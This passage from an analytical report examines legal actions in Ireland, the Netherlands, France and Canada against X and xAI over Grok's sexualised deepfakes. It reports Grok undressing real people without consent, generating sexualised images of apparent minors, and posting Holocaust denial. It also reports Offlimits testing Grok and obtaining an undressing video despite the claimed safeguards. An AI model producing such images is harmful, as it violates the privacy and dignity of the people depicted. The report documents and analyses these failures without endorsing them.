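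X would have a harder time getting a similar pause for an order about Grok's images, because the people in them have already been harmed and stopping Grok from undressing people in images should cost far less than rebuilding TikTok's data systems.

### Urgent requests compared with full inquiries

| DPC action | Began | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court application over posts used to train Grok | 6 August 2024 | X stopped using the posts on 9 August and made this permanent on 4 September | 3 days to stop, 4 weeks to close the case |
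| Request over Grok Bot data | Autumn 2026 | X reportedly suspended the training | Probably weeks |
| Inquiry into Grok's training data | April 2025 | No decision reported by early December 2026 | Almost 20 months so far |
| Inquiry into Grok's images | February 2026 | No decision reported by early December 2026 | More than 9 months so far |
| Inquiry into TikTok's data transfers | September 2021 | Fine and orders in April 2025, then a court pause | More than 3 years and 7 months |

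The times for the urgent steps do not include the talks that came before them. In 2024, X had been using the posts for three months when the DPC went to court. The difference is still very large.

Urgent steps are fast partly because they settle little. The 2024 undertaking covered one set of public posts, so the DPC needed a new request when X found another source of data two years later. Neither step removed anything from a model that X had already trained. The DPC also has to place considerable trust in X, because outsiders can test what images Grok will make but cannot easily see what data it was trained on.

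In a full inquiry, the DPC can demand internal records, decide whether X broke the law and order changes that apply across the EU. A decision that X needed a particular legal basis to train on people's posts would also help in later disputes, including those with other developers. But Grok changes much faster than the DPC decides cases, so X may have replaced its models several times before the DPC rules on the training it began investigating in April 2025.

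An urgent order to stop the harm and an inquiry to settle the law work best together. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) did roughly this over Grok's training data, though it started the inquiry seven months after the court case ended. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how its supervision staff also advise companies on AI products before launch. This voluntary process can prevent harm altogether, but only if the company consults the DPC and takes its advice.

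The DPC opened an inquiry over the sexualised images but did not announce an urgent court application. Section 134 looks well suited to the first days of January 2026 because the DPC, unlike the European Commission, did not need to open a formal case first. It could have immediately asked a court to stop X from letting Grok edit photographs of real people in the EU. The case for urgency was also stronger than in 2024, when the harm was a chatbot learning from public posts.

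X would probably have blamed its users or xAI, and the DPC would have had to show at short notice that the Dublin company was responsible. After X introduced restrictions on 14 January, the argument for an order would have been weaker. But in 2024 X stopped using the posts three days after the DPC first went to court. A similar result in the first week of January would have come while Grok was still posting hundreds of thousands of images a day.

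## The Netherlands: a civil injunction against xAI

Victims and charities can sue a company without waiting for a regulator. On 26 March 2026 a judge in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop Grok from generating undressed images of people who live in the Netherlands, seven weeks after the Dutch organisation Offlimits first wrote to the company. It was the first binding order by a European court against an AI image generator over non-consensual sexual images, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). Ofcom, the European Commission and the Irish data protection authority had opened cases by then, but none had ordered a change to Grok.

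### Why Offlimits sued

Offlimits began in 1995 as a hotline for reporting CSAM. It now also runs a helpline, which received more than 12,000 requests in 2025, over 9,000 of them about sexual images. Dutch law already banned making and sharing fake nudes of people without their consent, but Offlimits concluded that regulators were moving too slowly. Offlimits' *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) lists official investigations in nine countries and claims that none had led the companies to change what Grok could do. That claim is overstated, because X restricted Grok twice in January while several of those authorities were pressing it.

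On 4 February, Offlimits demanded that xAI, X Corp and X's Dublin company stop the undressing of Dutch residents and the generation of CSAM. One of X's usual Dutch lawyers replied that he was not acting in this case. The companies gave no substantive answer until 6 March, ten days after Offlimits served its summons.

### How summary proceedings work

In Dutch summary proceedings (*kort geding*), a single judge can issue a provisional order if the claimant has an urgent interest. The claimant has to make its case plausible but need not prove it in full. The ruling does not bind the court in a later full trial, but the judge can make it enforceable at once, even if the losing side appeals.

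Offlimits applied on 19 February, and the same day the court set a hearing for 12 March. The judgment came two weeks after the hearing and five weeks after the application. A full collective case would have been far slower. Offlimits says its earlier one against a Dutch porn site took more than two years. Offlimits had also used summary proceedings against the foreign porn site xHamster, and won in April 2023.

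Dutch law lets a foundation sue to protect other people's interests if its statutes cover those interests. Because Offlimits sought a ban and no damages, the judge applied a lighter set of conditions and did not require it to name any victims. This helps in a case about sexual images, since few victims want to attach their names to a lawsuit. The companies objected that Offlimits had not tried hard enough to negotiate first, as the law requires. The judge rejected this because the companies had ignored Offlimits' first letter, and Offlimits had accepted their later invitation to meet.

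### Jurisdiction over American companies

In *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026), case C/13/783613 / KG ZA 26-120, the Rechtbank Amsterdam had to explain why it could give orders to companies in California, Texas and Dublin.

For images of real people, the judge relied mainly on Article 79 of the GDPR, which lets people sue a "controller" (the company that decides why and how to use personal data) in the EU country where they live. xAI's own privacy policy for Europe names the American company as the controller of Dutch residents' data, and X's policy names the Dublin company. The Irish authority's lead role made no difference, because that role limits other regulators and does not stop people from going to court.

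The court's reasoning is weak where it treats Offlimits itself as the person whose data the companies used, although the GDPR protects only human beings. The summons made the better argument that a group representing victims can use the victims' right to sue in their own country, and it cited earlier Dutch rulings that had accepted this.

Images of invented children contain no real person's data, so the judge needed another basis for jurisdiction over the claims about CSAM. For the Dublin company, the judge used an EU rule that allows a lawsuit in the country where the damage occurs. For the American companies, the judge used a Dutch rule that lets a court hear closely connected claims together. The companies had argued their defence under Dutch law, and the judge took this as agreement that Dutch law applied.

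### The legal grounds and the blame on users

The judge held that undressing people in images without their consent breaches the GDPR, and that making CSAM possible breaches the general duty of care in Dutch civil law. Offlimits had also relied on the DSA, criminal law and people's rights over their own portraits, but the judge did not need these grounds.

xAI answered that the user makes the image and Grok is only the instrument. At the hearing it also argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not pay for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). The judge found that this did not matter for an injunction. A court can order a company to prevent harm without first deciding whether the company is liable for it, and xAI was the obvious company to order because it controls what Grok can do.

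This is a strong answer because it avoids the dispute that xAI most wants to have, though it leaves that dispute open. The judge called xAI an "internet intermediary", a generous description of a company whose own system makes the pictures. xAI was still pressing the point in its July lawsuit against a Grok user. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI was also facing lawsuits in which plaintiffs argue the opposite.

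Jahangir reads the judgment in light of *Russmedia*, a December 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court. The ruling made an online marketplace responsible under the GDPR for checking consent before it published an advertisement containing sensitive personal data. Offlimits relied heavily on *Russmedia*, but the Amsterdam judge never mentioned it in the judgment. An appeal court could therefore reject the comparison between Grok and a marketplace without undermining the judge's stated reasons.

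### xAI's safeguards and the video of 9 March

The companies said they shared Offlimits' aims and had already met them. Their lawyers wrote on 6 March that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok permitted such images. The lawyers said that filters against sexualised images of children had been in place since 4 January and worldwide safeguards for real people since 20 January, the same date X had given Brazil's agencies.

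The two sides met on 9 March. Later that day Offlimits used Grok to turn a photograph of a real man into a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. The companies did not dispute this in court. Screenshots of the video became the most important evidence in the case.

The judgment's chronology puts the companies' categorical denial three days before the video. Elsewhere the judgment gives both the same date, and PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) places the denial "that very morning". In their letter of 9 March, the companies instead asked Offlimits for the account, tool and prompts it had used, so they could investigate. The wrong date makes the companies look slightly worse than they were, but it hardly affects the outcome, because the denial was wrong on 9 March whenever they wrote it.

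The judge found other problems with the defence:

- The companies said that Grok could not generate CSAM, but also that nobody could technically guarantee full compliance.
- They said the January safeguards covered Grok on X and on its website, and apparently left out the standalone app.
- They had repeated Offlimits' prompts and reported that Grok refused them, but only for the version inside X.
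- They had never tested prompts that gave a child's age, because making such images is illegal.

The last of these deserves some sympathy, since a company that tests whether its AI can generate CSAM may commit a crime if it does. Offlimits took that risk for its own research, using only invented children. But a company cannot credibly say that a safeguard always works if it has not tested it.

The evidence about children was weaker than the video evidence. Offlimits submitted a sexualised but not naked image of an invented girl it described as about 14. The judge said the girl's age was impossible to establish and left open whether the image was illegal. For the judge, it was enough that users could test the limits of the filters and that the companies had not shown the filters would withstand this.

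One video cannot show how often Grok's safeguards failed, so the decision depended on who had to resolve that doubt. The judge effectively put the burden on the companies. This seems right for an urgent case, because xAI can measure how often its filters fail, while a charity can only try a few prompts from outside. Whether the man in the video consented could be a point on appeal. Offlimits had used only consenting people in its earlier research, and if he had agreed too, the video breached nobody's privacy, though it would still show that Grok didn't ask about consent.

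### What each company has to do

| Company | What the judge banned | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Generating or distributing sexual images with a function that partly or wholly undresses people who live in the Netherlands, without their explicit consent | €10 million for both bans together |
| xAI | Producing, distributing, offering, publicly displaying or possessing sexual images in the Netherlands with a function that generates CSAM as Dutch law defines it | As above |
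| X Corp | Offering Grok as part of X while Grok breaches the ban on undressing | €10 million |
| X's Dublin company | Offering Grok as part of X while Grok breaches the bans on undressing and CSAM | €10 million |

Each company must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied, and how. The published orders set no deadline for this, although Offlimits had asked for one of ten working days and Jahangir reports it as part of the ruling. The orders against X Corp and the Dublin company also cite the wrong paragraph numbers when describing what the companies must confirm. This is plainly a clerical error, but the companies could use it to dispute a penalty for failing to confirm.

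X Corp received a narrower ban because it does not provide X in the Netherlands. The judge had no jurisdiction over images of invented children that X Corp spreads elsewhere, but did have jurisdiction over images that undress Dutch residents, because the harm reaches them at home wherever the images appear.

The bans on offering Grok within X may be the most powerful part of the judgment, because the Indonesian and Philippine blocks left Grok available there. The judge ordered the companies that run X to remove Grok if xAI failed to comply.

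### €100,000 a day

Each company owes €100,000 for every day or part of a day on which it disobeys, so continuous disobedience would reach the €10 million cap after 100 days. If the penalties had started on the day of the judgment, they would have reached the cap on 3 July 2026.

Offlimits (2026) announced a single cap of €10 million, and Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, also gives one figure. The judge's reasoning mentions only one amount too, but the orders set a separate cap for each company, so together they could owe up to €300,000 a day and €30 million in total. The €30 million is about $35 million, or 0.2% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue.

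A company also pays the same for a day with one illegal image as for a day with thousands, and nothing more once it reaches the cap. A developer could decide to pay rather than comply, and Offlimits would then have to return to court to seek a higher penalty.

### Does the order apply worldwide?

Offlimits says the ban on undressing applies everywhere because Grok does not check where the people in its pictures live, and its lawyer, Karlijn Han, told Jahangir the same.

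The order's wording supports much of this. The ban protects people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. If a man in Texas gets Grok to generate an undressed image of a woman living in Utrecht without her consent, xAI breaches the order, so disabling the function only for users in the Netherlands would not be enough. xAI could check where each person depicted lives and whether they consent, which seems impractical, or stop Grok from undressing real people for any user. It could hardly call the second option unreasonable, as it told the court that it had already done this worldwide.

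But the order gives no rights to a woman in Brazil whom Grok undresses. xAI owes Offlimits a penalty only if Offlimits can show that Grok undressed someone who lives in the Netherlands. The ban on CSAM is also explicitly limited to the Netherlands, so blocking the function there might satisfy it. In practice, an honest developer would therefore have to comply with the order worldwide, but Offlimits can enforce it much more narrowly.

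### After the judgment

By early December 2026, neither side appeared to have publicly announced an appeal, a written confirmation of compliance or a payment. xAI did not respond in March when reporters asked about the ruling. The companies had four weeks to appeal, until 23 April, and may have done so without publicity. The appeal court took 14 months to uphold the order against xHamster.

Offlimits has not announced a penalty payment and would have good reason to, so it has probably not received one. xAI may have complied, Offlimits may have been unable to prove a breach, or the parties may still be arguing. Investigators found explicit fakes of famous women on Grok in June, but they would breach the order only if one of the women lived in the Netherlands. Under Dutch law, the claim to each day's penalty expires after six months unless the claimant takes formal steps to preserve it.

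Collecting the money would be easiest from the Dublin company, because EU courts enforce each other's judgments once the original court has fixed the final sum. Collecting from xAI would be harder, because many American states do not enforce foreign fines and penalties, and xAI could argue that a Dutch periodic penalty is one.

### What private lawsuits can and cannot do

A private claimant can choose its own target and timing. Offlimits sued xAI and both X companies together, which Ofcom and the Commission could not do under their online safety laws, and the order it won against xAI also covers the standalone app. The judge ordered the losing side to pay Offlimits only €2,226.57 in costs, including €1,177 for its lawyers. The victims' charity Fonds Slachtofferhulp supported the case, and organisations without such backing may struggle to bring one.

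The bigger weakness is that Offlimits had only its own screenshots as evidence, while a regulator can demand internal records on how the filters work and how often they fail. Claimants in American lawsuits can usually demand documents before trial. Outsiders would need xAI's records to prove, for example, the allegation in a proposed California class action that xAI uses the abusive images Grok makes to train it further, as reported in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

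Dutch courts are hearing more such cases against technology companies. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom won summary proceedings against Meta in October 2025. In November 2026 Meta was defending another case in Amsterdam, over "creepshots" and its AI glasses. Meta called the case nonsense and said the glasses were not to blame, according to Drimble's *Meta noemt kort geding in Amsterdam onzin* (2026). That defence resembles xAI's but is stronger for a camera, which only records a scene.

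## France: a criminal investigation of X, xAI and Elon Musk

Prosecutors can search a company's premises for the internal records that Offlimits lacked. On 3 February 2026 French police searched X's offices in Paris as part of a criminal investigation that had begun a year earlier over X's recommendation algorithm and had since grown to include Grok. In May, prosecutors asked investigating judges to take over the case and to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three American companies under formal investigation. By early December 2026 the judges had not publicly done so.

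### From the algorithm to Grok

On 12 January 2025 the Paris public prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris) received two complaints alleging that X's algorithm had been used for foreign interference, one from a member of parliament and one from a senior official at a public institution (Parquet de Paris, 2025). The MP was Eric Bothorel, of President Emmanuel Macron's party. *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Bothorel complained of a narrower range of views on X and of Musk's personal interventions in running it.

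In July 2025 the prosecutors handed the investigation to the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces. They named two suspected offences: tampering with a data-processing system and fraudulently extracting data from one. Prosecutors normally use these charges against hackers. Using them against a company for how it runs its own algorithm is a bold theory, because the prosecutors will have to explain how X can tamper with its own system.

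X denied the allegations and said it would not comply. It said the authorities wanted access to its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts. If that is accurate, X had good reason to object to handing over so much data. But it also refused access to the algorithm, which is probably the best evidence for or against the allegation.

Grok became part of the case in November 2025, after it wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection. Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Grok later posted a correction. On 2 January 2026, Bothorel and another MP, Arthur Delaporte, reported the sexual deepfakes, and the prosecutors added them to the existing investigation that day. This was ten days before Ofcom opened its case and more than three weeks before the European Commission did.

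### The search and the summonses

The gendarmerie's cybercrime unit carried out the search in February, with Europol, the EU's police agency, present. According to DDG's *Raid on X's French Offices and Summons of Elon Musk* (2026), an analysis by a French law firm, investigators wanted data on content moderation, technical details of the algorithms, material about Grok and internal documents on how X made decisions.

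In a search, the investigators, rather than the company, choose what to take. But investigators in Paris can get only what the local staff hold or can open, and the most useful records on Grok's launch are probably in the United States. The prosecutors have not said what they found. The search also had no visible effect on Grok, which generated a video undressing a man for Offlimits five weeks later.

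X called the search "an abusive act of law enforcement theater", as quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). The complaint had some substance, because the prosecutors had confirmed the search on X while it was under way and announced that they were leaving the platform, but publicity does not make a search unjustified.

On the day of the search, the prosecutors summoned Musk and Yaccarino to attend voluntary interviews on 20 April and called X employees as witnesses for the same week. In a voluntary interview, investigators can question a suspect but cannot detain them. The Parquet de Paris (2026) said the two could use the interviews to explain their position and any steps they planned to comply with the law.

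Neither came, but DPA's *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (2026) points out that they were not obliged to, so their absence is weaker evidence of non-cooperation than a missed binding deadline would be. Staying away was also legally sensible. Uren (2026), in *Musk Snubs French Authorities*, asks why anyone would answer uncomfortable questions and risk arrest if they did not have to.

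### The suspected offences

The prosecutors opened the judicial investigation on 6 May and announced it the next day. The Parquet de Paris (2026) listed nine suspected offences, which fall into five groups.

| Subject | Suspected offences | Added to the case |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm and data extraction | Tampering with a data-processing system; fraudulently extracting data from one (both as an organised group) | July 2025 |
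| Holocaust denial | Denying a crime against humanity, with the help of Grok | November 2025 |
| Sexual images | Complicity in possessing CSAM and distributing it as an organised group; publishing AI-generated sexual content that shows a person without their consent | By February 2026 |
| Illegal trade | Running an online platform to enable illegal transactions, as an organised group | By February 2026 |
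| Personal data and messages | Collecting personal data unlawfully; processing it without proper security; violating the secrecy of electronic correspondence | May 2026 |

The prosecutors have not explained why they added the last group. It may have come out of the search.

They asked the judges to place these companies and people under formal investigation:

- X.AI Holdings Corp, which owned xAI and X when the images appeared
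- X Corp
- xAI
- Elon Musk, as the person who managed X in practice
- Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive from May 2023 to July 2025

The list does not include X's Dublin company, although it provides X in the EU, so all five are based outside the reach of French police unless someone travels. Yaccarino left five months before xAI added one-click image editing, so she can hardly be responsible for that decision. But she ran X during part of the period covered by the algorithm complaints, which may explain why she is listed. The prosecutors did not say which offences concerned which person.

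Under French law, executives are not automatically guilty of their company's offences, but DDG explains that they can be personally liable if an offence results from their own decisions, omissions or organisational failures. For complicity, prosecutors also have to show that a person knowingly helped someone else commit it. They should find it easy to prove that Musk controls X and harder to prove what he knew, although his posts in early January about Grok's bikini pictures show that he knew at least part of what people were using Grok for.

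The possible fines for the companies are small, so the main threat is to the executives. In January the prosecutors said the deepfake offence carries a maximum of two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to the Hungarian news report *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében* (itmania.hu). French law allows companies to be fined up to five times as much as a person, so xAI would risk €300,000, the same as three days of the penalty in the Dutch injunction. Distributing CSAM as an organised group carries a maximum of ten years in prison and a €500,000 fine, or €2.5 million for a company.

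### How a French criminal case proceeds

A serious case can go through four stages:

1. In the preliminary inquiry, a prosecutor directs the police. This stage lasted from January 2025 until May 2026.
2. In a judicial investigation, an investigating judge takes over. The judge must look for evidence in the suspects' favour as well as against them, and can order searches and expert reports and issue warrants.
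3. The judge can place a suspect under formal investigation (*mise en examen*) if there is serious or consistent evidence that they took part in the offence. The suspect's lawyers can then read the file and ask for further investigation, and the judge can impose restrictions on the suspect.
4. When the investigation ends, the judge either drops the case or sends it to trial. Only the trial court can convict.

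English-language reports often translate the French term for formal investigation as "charges", which makes the case sound more advanced than it is. In May the prosecutors made a request, which the judges can refuse.

A suspect cannot stop the case by staying abroad. The prosecutors asked the judges to summon Musk and the others and, if they do not appear, to issue warrants, which would be enough to place them under formal investigation. The judges could later send the case to trial without them. French courts can convict people in their absence, although someone who did not know about the trial can usually demand a new one.

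A French arrest warrant would let police detain Musk if he landed in France. If the judges also issued a European arrest warrant, the courts of other EU countries would normally have to hand him over. This could inconvenience Musk, whose company Tesla has a factory near Berlin. Countries outside the EU would each decide whether to act on a French request. The United States is very unlikely to extradite him, since the act must be a crime in both countries and the Secretary of State makes the final decision. In practice, a warrant would probably restrict where Musk travels without bringing him to court.

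Once a company is under formal investigation, a judge can make it deposit money or ban it from an activity connected with the suspected offence. The ban is the closest thing in the French case to an interim measure. It could in theory apply to Grok's image tools, though enforcing it against companies in the United States would be difficult.

### The arrest of Telegram's founder

French prosecutors have put pressure on a technology executive before. In August 2024 police arrested Pavel Durov, founder of the messaging app Telegram, when he landed near Paris. Telegram had been ignoring official requests from French investigators, according to Noude (2026), *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*. Judges placed Durov under formal investigation and at first barred him from leaving France. Within a month Telegram said it would give the authorities the IP addresses and phone numbers of users who broke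 its rules, in response to valid legal requests.

The timing suggests that personal liability can change a company's behaviour much faster than a fine. But the arrest depended on Durov, a French citizen, coming to France. Uren argues that the platforms pose different problems because Musk is American and has his government's support, and X already had a moderation system. A wider objection to arresting executives is that governments that punish dissent can use the same tactic, and that an executive who fears prison may remove lawful posts to be safe.

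### Did Musk encourage the controversy to raise X's value?

On 17 March the prosecutors told the US Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, that they also suspected someone might have deliberately created the controversy over Grok's deepfakes. The aim would have been to raise the value of X and xAI before the merged SpaceX group's stock market listing, planned for June. CP24's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026) reports, citing *Le Monde*, that the prosecutors saw several of Musk's posts as encouraging people to make the images. He had reacted to Grok's undressing function with delighted emojis and shared the picture of himself in a bikini. He also posted rankings that showed Grok among the most downloaded apps in some countries, according to The Connexion's *Elon Musk criticises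 French officials after they share information with US counterparts*. The app's average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December.

The evidence of intent, the main point, is thin. Musk's posts are also consistent with amusement or ordinary promotion, and the rise in downloads shows that the controversy brought attention to Grok but not that anyone planned it. X restricted the image tools within ten days of the surge, whereas a company seeking publicity might have waited. SpaceX later warned investors that it could lose access to markets because of inquiries into the images. The listing went ahead in June, but its success does not show whether the scandal helped.

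The theory has some credibility because American authorities had accused Musk of misleading investors before. He settled with the SEC in 2018 over posts about Tesla, and in March 2026 a US court found that he had misled investors over his purchase of Twitter. The company has denied all wrongdoing in the French case. Musk reportedly responded to the suspicion about the share value by insulting the prosecutors in French. It is unclear whether the SEC opened an investigation.

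### The American refusal

A French request for mutual legal assistance goes through France's justice ministry to an office of the US Justice Department, which can ask American courts to compel witnesses or obtain documents. Under the treaty between them, either country can refuse a request that concerns a political offence or would damage its essential interests.

In mid-April, days before the planned interviews, the Justice Department refused to help the French investigators. Its letter, seen by *The Wall Street Journal*, called France's requests an effort to involve the United States in "a politically charged criminal proceeding", according to Brussels Signal's *US Justice Department refuses to help French counterpart investigating X* (2026). The department argued that France was using criminal law to regulate a "public square" in a way that violated the US First Amendment, which protects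 free speech.

The Paris prosecutors said they had no knowledge of the letter (Sultan and Hummel, 2026, *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe*). This casts little doubt on the refusal, because the letter was addressed to the French justice ministry. An xAI official also publicly thanked the Justice Department for rejecting an attempt to make Musk and several employees sit for interviews.

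The First Amendment argument has force for the parts of the case about Holocaust denial and X's choices about which posts to promote, because American law generally protects both. The argument is a poor reason to refuse help over CSAM, which the First Amendment does not protect, or over non-consensual intimate imagery, which is a federal crime to publish in the United States. The prosecutors made a refusal easier by combining these subjects in one case. A separate request about Grok's images would have been harder to dismiss as an attack on free speech, though the Justice Department might have refused it anyway.

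French judges can still use what the gendarmes seized, the publicly available images, Musk's public posts, and their own tests of Grok. They can ask the Irish authorities for help with X's Dublin company. From August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence is due to let judges directly order online services to produce users' data, which might include the instructions people gave Grok. French authorities have shared parts of the file with the attorneys general of California and New York, who decide for themselves whether to investigate. But the judges have no obvious way to compel testimony from xAI's engineers or obtain the internal messages that would show what managers knew before the launch.

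### Is the case political?

X called the investigation "politically motivated" from the start, and Musk called the search a "political attack". The prosecutors reply that the French constitution guarantees the independence of the judiciary, and that they acted on complaints in order to enforce the law and protect victims.

X can point out that the first complaint came from an MP in the president's party and that French prosecutors work under the justice minister. Since 2013, however, the law has barred the minister from giving instructions in individual cases. X can also cite the foreign minister, who in October accused Musk of "online harassment" of European leaders and warned of interference in the 2027 presidential election (Oduah, 2026, *France accuses Elon Musk of 'online harassment' of Europe leaders*). Noude reports that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section,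 called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in a book due out in September. Publishing this while judges were considering her office's request was unwise.

The American letter also accused France of trying to regulate a business by prosecuting it. The prosecutors gave this argument some support by saying their ultimate aim was to make X comply with French law, since that is usually a regulator's job.

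However, the same cybercrime section has investigated TikTok, Telegram and the French chat site Coco, so it has not singled out Musk. The images existed and were public, whatever the motives of the people who complained about them. Investigating judges have much stronger protection from government interference than prosecutors do, so the accusation of political motivation will be harder to sustain if they examine the evidence and place Musk under formal investigation.

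### The case by December 2026

In June the French child-protection charity e-Enfance, which runs a national helpline for young victims of online abuse, joined the case as a civil party. This status lets victims and some associations see the file through their lawyers, request investigative steps and claim damages. e-Enfance's *Pédocriminalité en ligne, contenus sexuels générés par IA* (2026) alleges that X stopped using a CSAM detection system and blocked some reported content only in France. The charity's participation gives the judges a source of evidence that does not depend on X or the US government.

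In August, *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) relayed press reports that magistrates were considering whether to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences, which could in theory lead to a block on the platform. Nobody has officially confirmed the reports. In January, Brazil's agencies had made a similar argument about Grok's images.

Brousse was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in late August, so the judges had probably not taken that step by then. By early December, neither the judges nor the prosecutors had announced a formal investigation of any of the five, a warrant or a trial. The investigation of Durov was still open in April 2026, 20 months after his arrest, and in his case the judges had the suspect in France.

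## Canada and the United States: privacy and consumer protection law

French prosecutors could not count on American help to obtain xAI's internal records, but Canada's Privacy Commissioner got detailed written answers from both xAI and X Corp, even though he cannot fine companies or issue orders to them. On 11 June 2026 he concluded that both had broken Canadian privacy law. The British, Irish and EU cases were still undecided in early December. In the United States, where both companies are based, Virginia and Oregon sued in November, but federal agencies appear to have brought no case.

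### Canada's findings

Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, had been investigating X since 27 February 2025 over its use of Canadians' personal data to train AI. On 14 January 2026 he expanded that investigation to cover Grok's sexualised images and opened a related one into xAI, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026).

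Dufresne enforces the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, which applies to a foreign company with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, even if it has no office there. X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada and xAI about 1.3 million, so the connection was easy to show. Dufresne could therefore examine the standalone Grok app, which Ofcom could not.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada reports the companies' answers in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). X Corp had written a privacy assessment for the image model that Grok adopted in December 2024, but only updated it in March 2026 to cover Grok Imagine, the improved model that xAI had introduced in July 2025. xAI had assessed Grok in general but not Grok's public account on X, because it thought the account only gave users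 another way to reach existing functions. xAI also rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk, given its safeguards.

xAI's reason for leaving out the account is poor, because a picture in a private chat does much less harm than the same picture posted under a woman's own photograph. The gap may interest the Irish regulator, which is investigating whether X made the impact assessment that the GDPR requires. X's Dublin company may hold documents that the Canadians never saw, though.

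The findings also date the one-click "Edit Image" button to 23 and 24 December, several days before the 29 December launch that other accounts describe. According to the findings, people had been able to ask Grok's account to edit images since about April 2025. xAI could argue that the December launch therefore changed little, but this also means the company had about eight months to notice what people might do with the tool.

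### Consent from the person in the picture

Dufresne treated a deepfake of an identifiable person as that person's personal information, even though what it shows is false. He held that the law required express consent because sexual images are sensitive and people who post ordinary photographs of themselves do not expect strangers to make such images from them. The companies admitted that they had no process for obtaining this consent.

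X Corp and xAI argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and that the user is therefore the one handling the personal information. They also argued that the law did not require them to obtain consent, because people use Grok for personal and artistic purposes. Dufresne replied that the companies collect the photographs and prompts, and run the tool that turns them into images, as part of a business.

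Dufresne accepted that checking the consent of everyone in a picture may be impractical for a general chatbot, but he concluded that a company that cannot check consent needs safeguards that prevent sexualised deepfakes. This is a sensible approach, though the argument about who handles the data could apply to almost any photo editor that runs on a company's servers. He limited his findings to sexualised deepfakes, where the harm is serious and few users have a good reason to object to a refusal.

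### What the companies promised Canada

X Corp said it had started its crisis protocol on 28 December, but the main technical restrictions came more than ten days later. It also said its measures had roughly halved "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok", without giving the original number. xAI supplied no figures for the standalone app.

The dates the companies gave also differ between countries. They told Dufresne that on 8 January they had stopped Grok's public account from undressing people, and that on 14 January they had applied the same protection to the standalone app and website. They told Brazilian officials and the Amsterdam court that their worldwide safeguards dated from 20 January, and the court understood that these did not cover the standalone app. The companies may have been describing successive measures, but an authority that saw only its own correspondence would have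 had no reason to ask whether they were.

Dufresne recommended that the companies immediately suspend Grok Imagine on every product until they could prove its safeguards worked. They refused, saying their new measures made a suspension unnecessary. They accepted his other recommendations, which included regular monitoring and a process for assessing new products. They also promised quarterly reports and independent audits until the problem is fully resolved, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). The audits Dufresne recommended cover all three ways of using Grok, which is more than the companies have publicly promised Ofcom or the European Commission.

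Dufresne classed the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. Two of the promised improvements were due within six months, by about 11 December 2026. His office does not appear to have published any of the companies' reports by early December, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies have kept their promises.

If they break it, Dufresne can ask the Federal Court to enforce the law, a process he described as long and expensive, according to the news report *Grok’s sexualized deepfakes violate Canada’s privacy law, watchdog rules* (2026). His office published findings against Facebook in April 2019, and the Federal Court of Appeal ruled in the office's favour only in September 2024, more than five years later. The office had also run into the limits of its powers when it investigated Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company.

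Dufresne's lack of enforcement power may partly explain the speed. Companies have less reason to fight non-binding findings in court, and he relied on written answers and public sources instead of inspecting the companies' systems. The Canadian government has promised to modernise the privacy law, and Dufresne wants the reform to include orders and fines. The day before he published his findings, the government introduced a separate bill with safety rules for social media and chatbots.

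### Why American states went first

The United States has no federal counterpart to Ofcom and no general federal privacy law. But every state bans deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general can sue over them without waiting for the federal government. American courts can also force the companies to hand over internal documents, force their managers to testify, and enforce penalties against their assets. Foreign authorities can do little of this without American help.

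US federal law covers part of the harm. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can act against those that don't. The removal duty applies to services that mainly host users' posts, so it probably does not cover the standalone Grok app. The Act's narrow definition of intimate images also leaves out most pictures of women in bikinis.

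The FTC can also sue companies for deceptive or unfair conduct. A consumer coalition asked for an investigation of Grok's "Spicy" mode in August 2025, and Winters (2026), of the Consumer Federation of America, urged regulators in January to open investigations publicly. Later that month, CyberScoop noted that the FTC and the Justice Department had remained silent. Agencies often investigate confidentially, so their silence doesn't prove they declined to act. The Justice Department openly helped Musk's companies abroad by refusing to assist France and applying to support X's case against its EU fine.

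In January the US Senate unanimously passed the Defiance Act, which would let people sue over sexual AI images made without their consent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. The bill still needed approval from the House of Representatives.

### From California's letter to Baltimore's lawsuit

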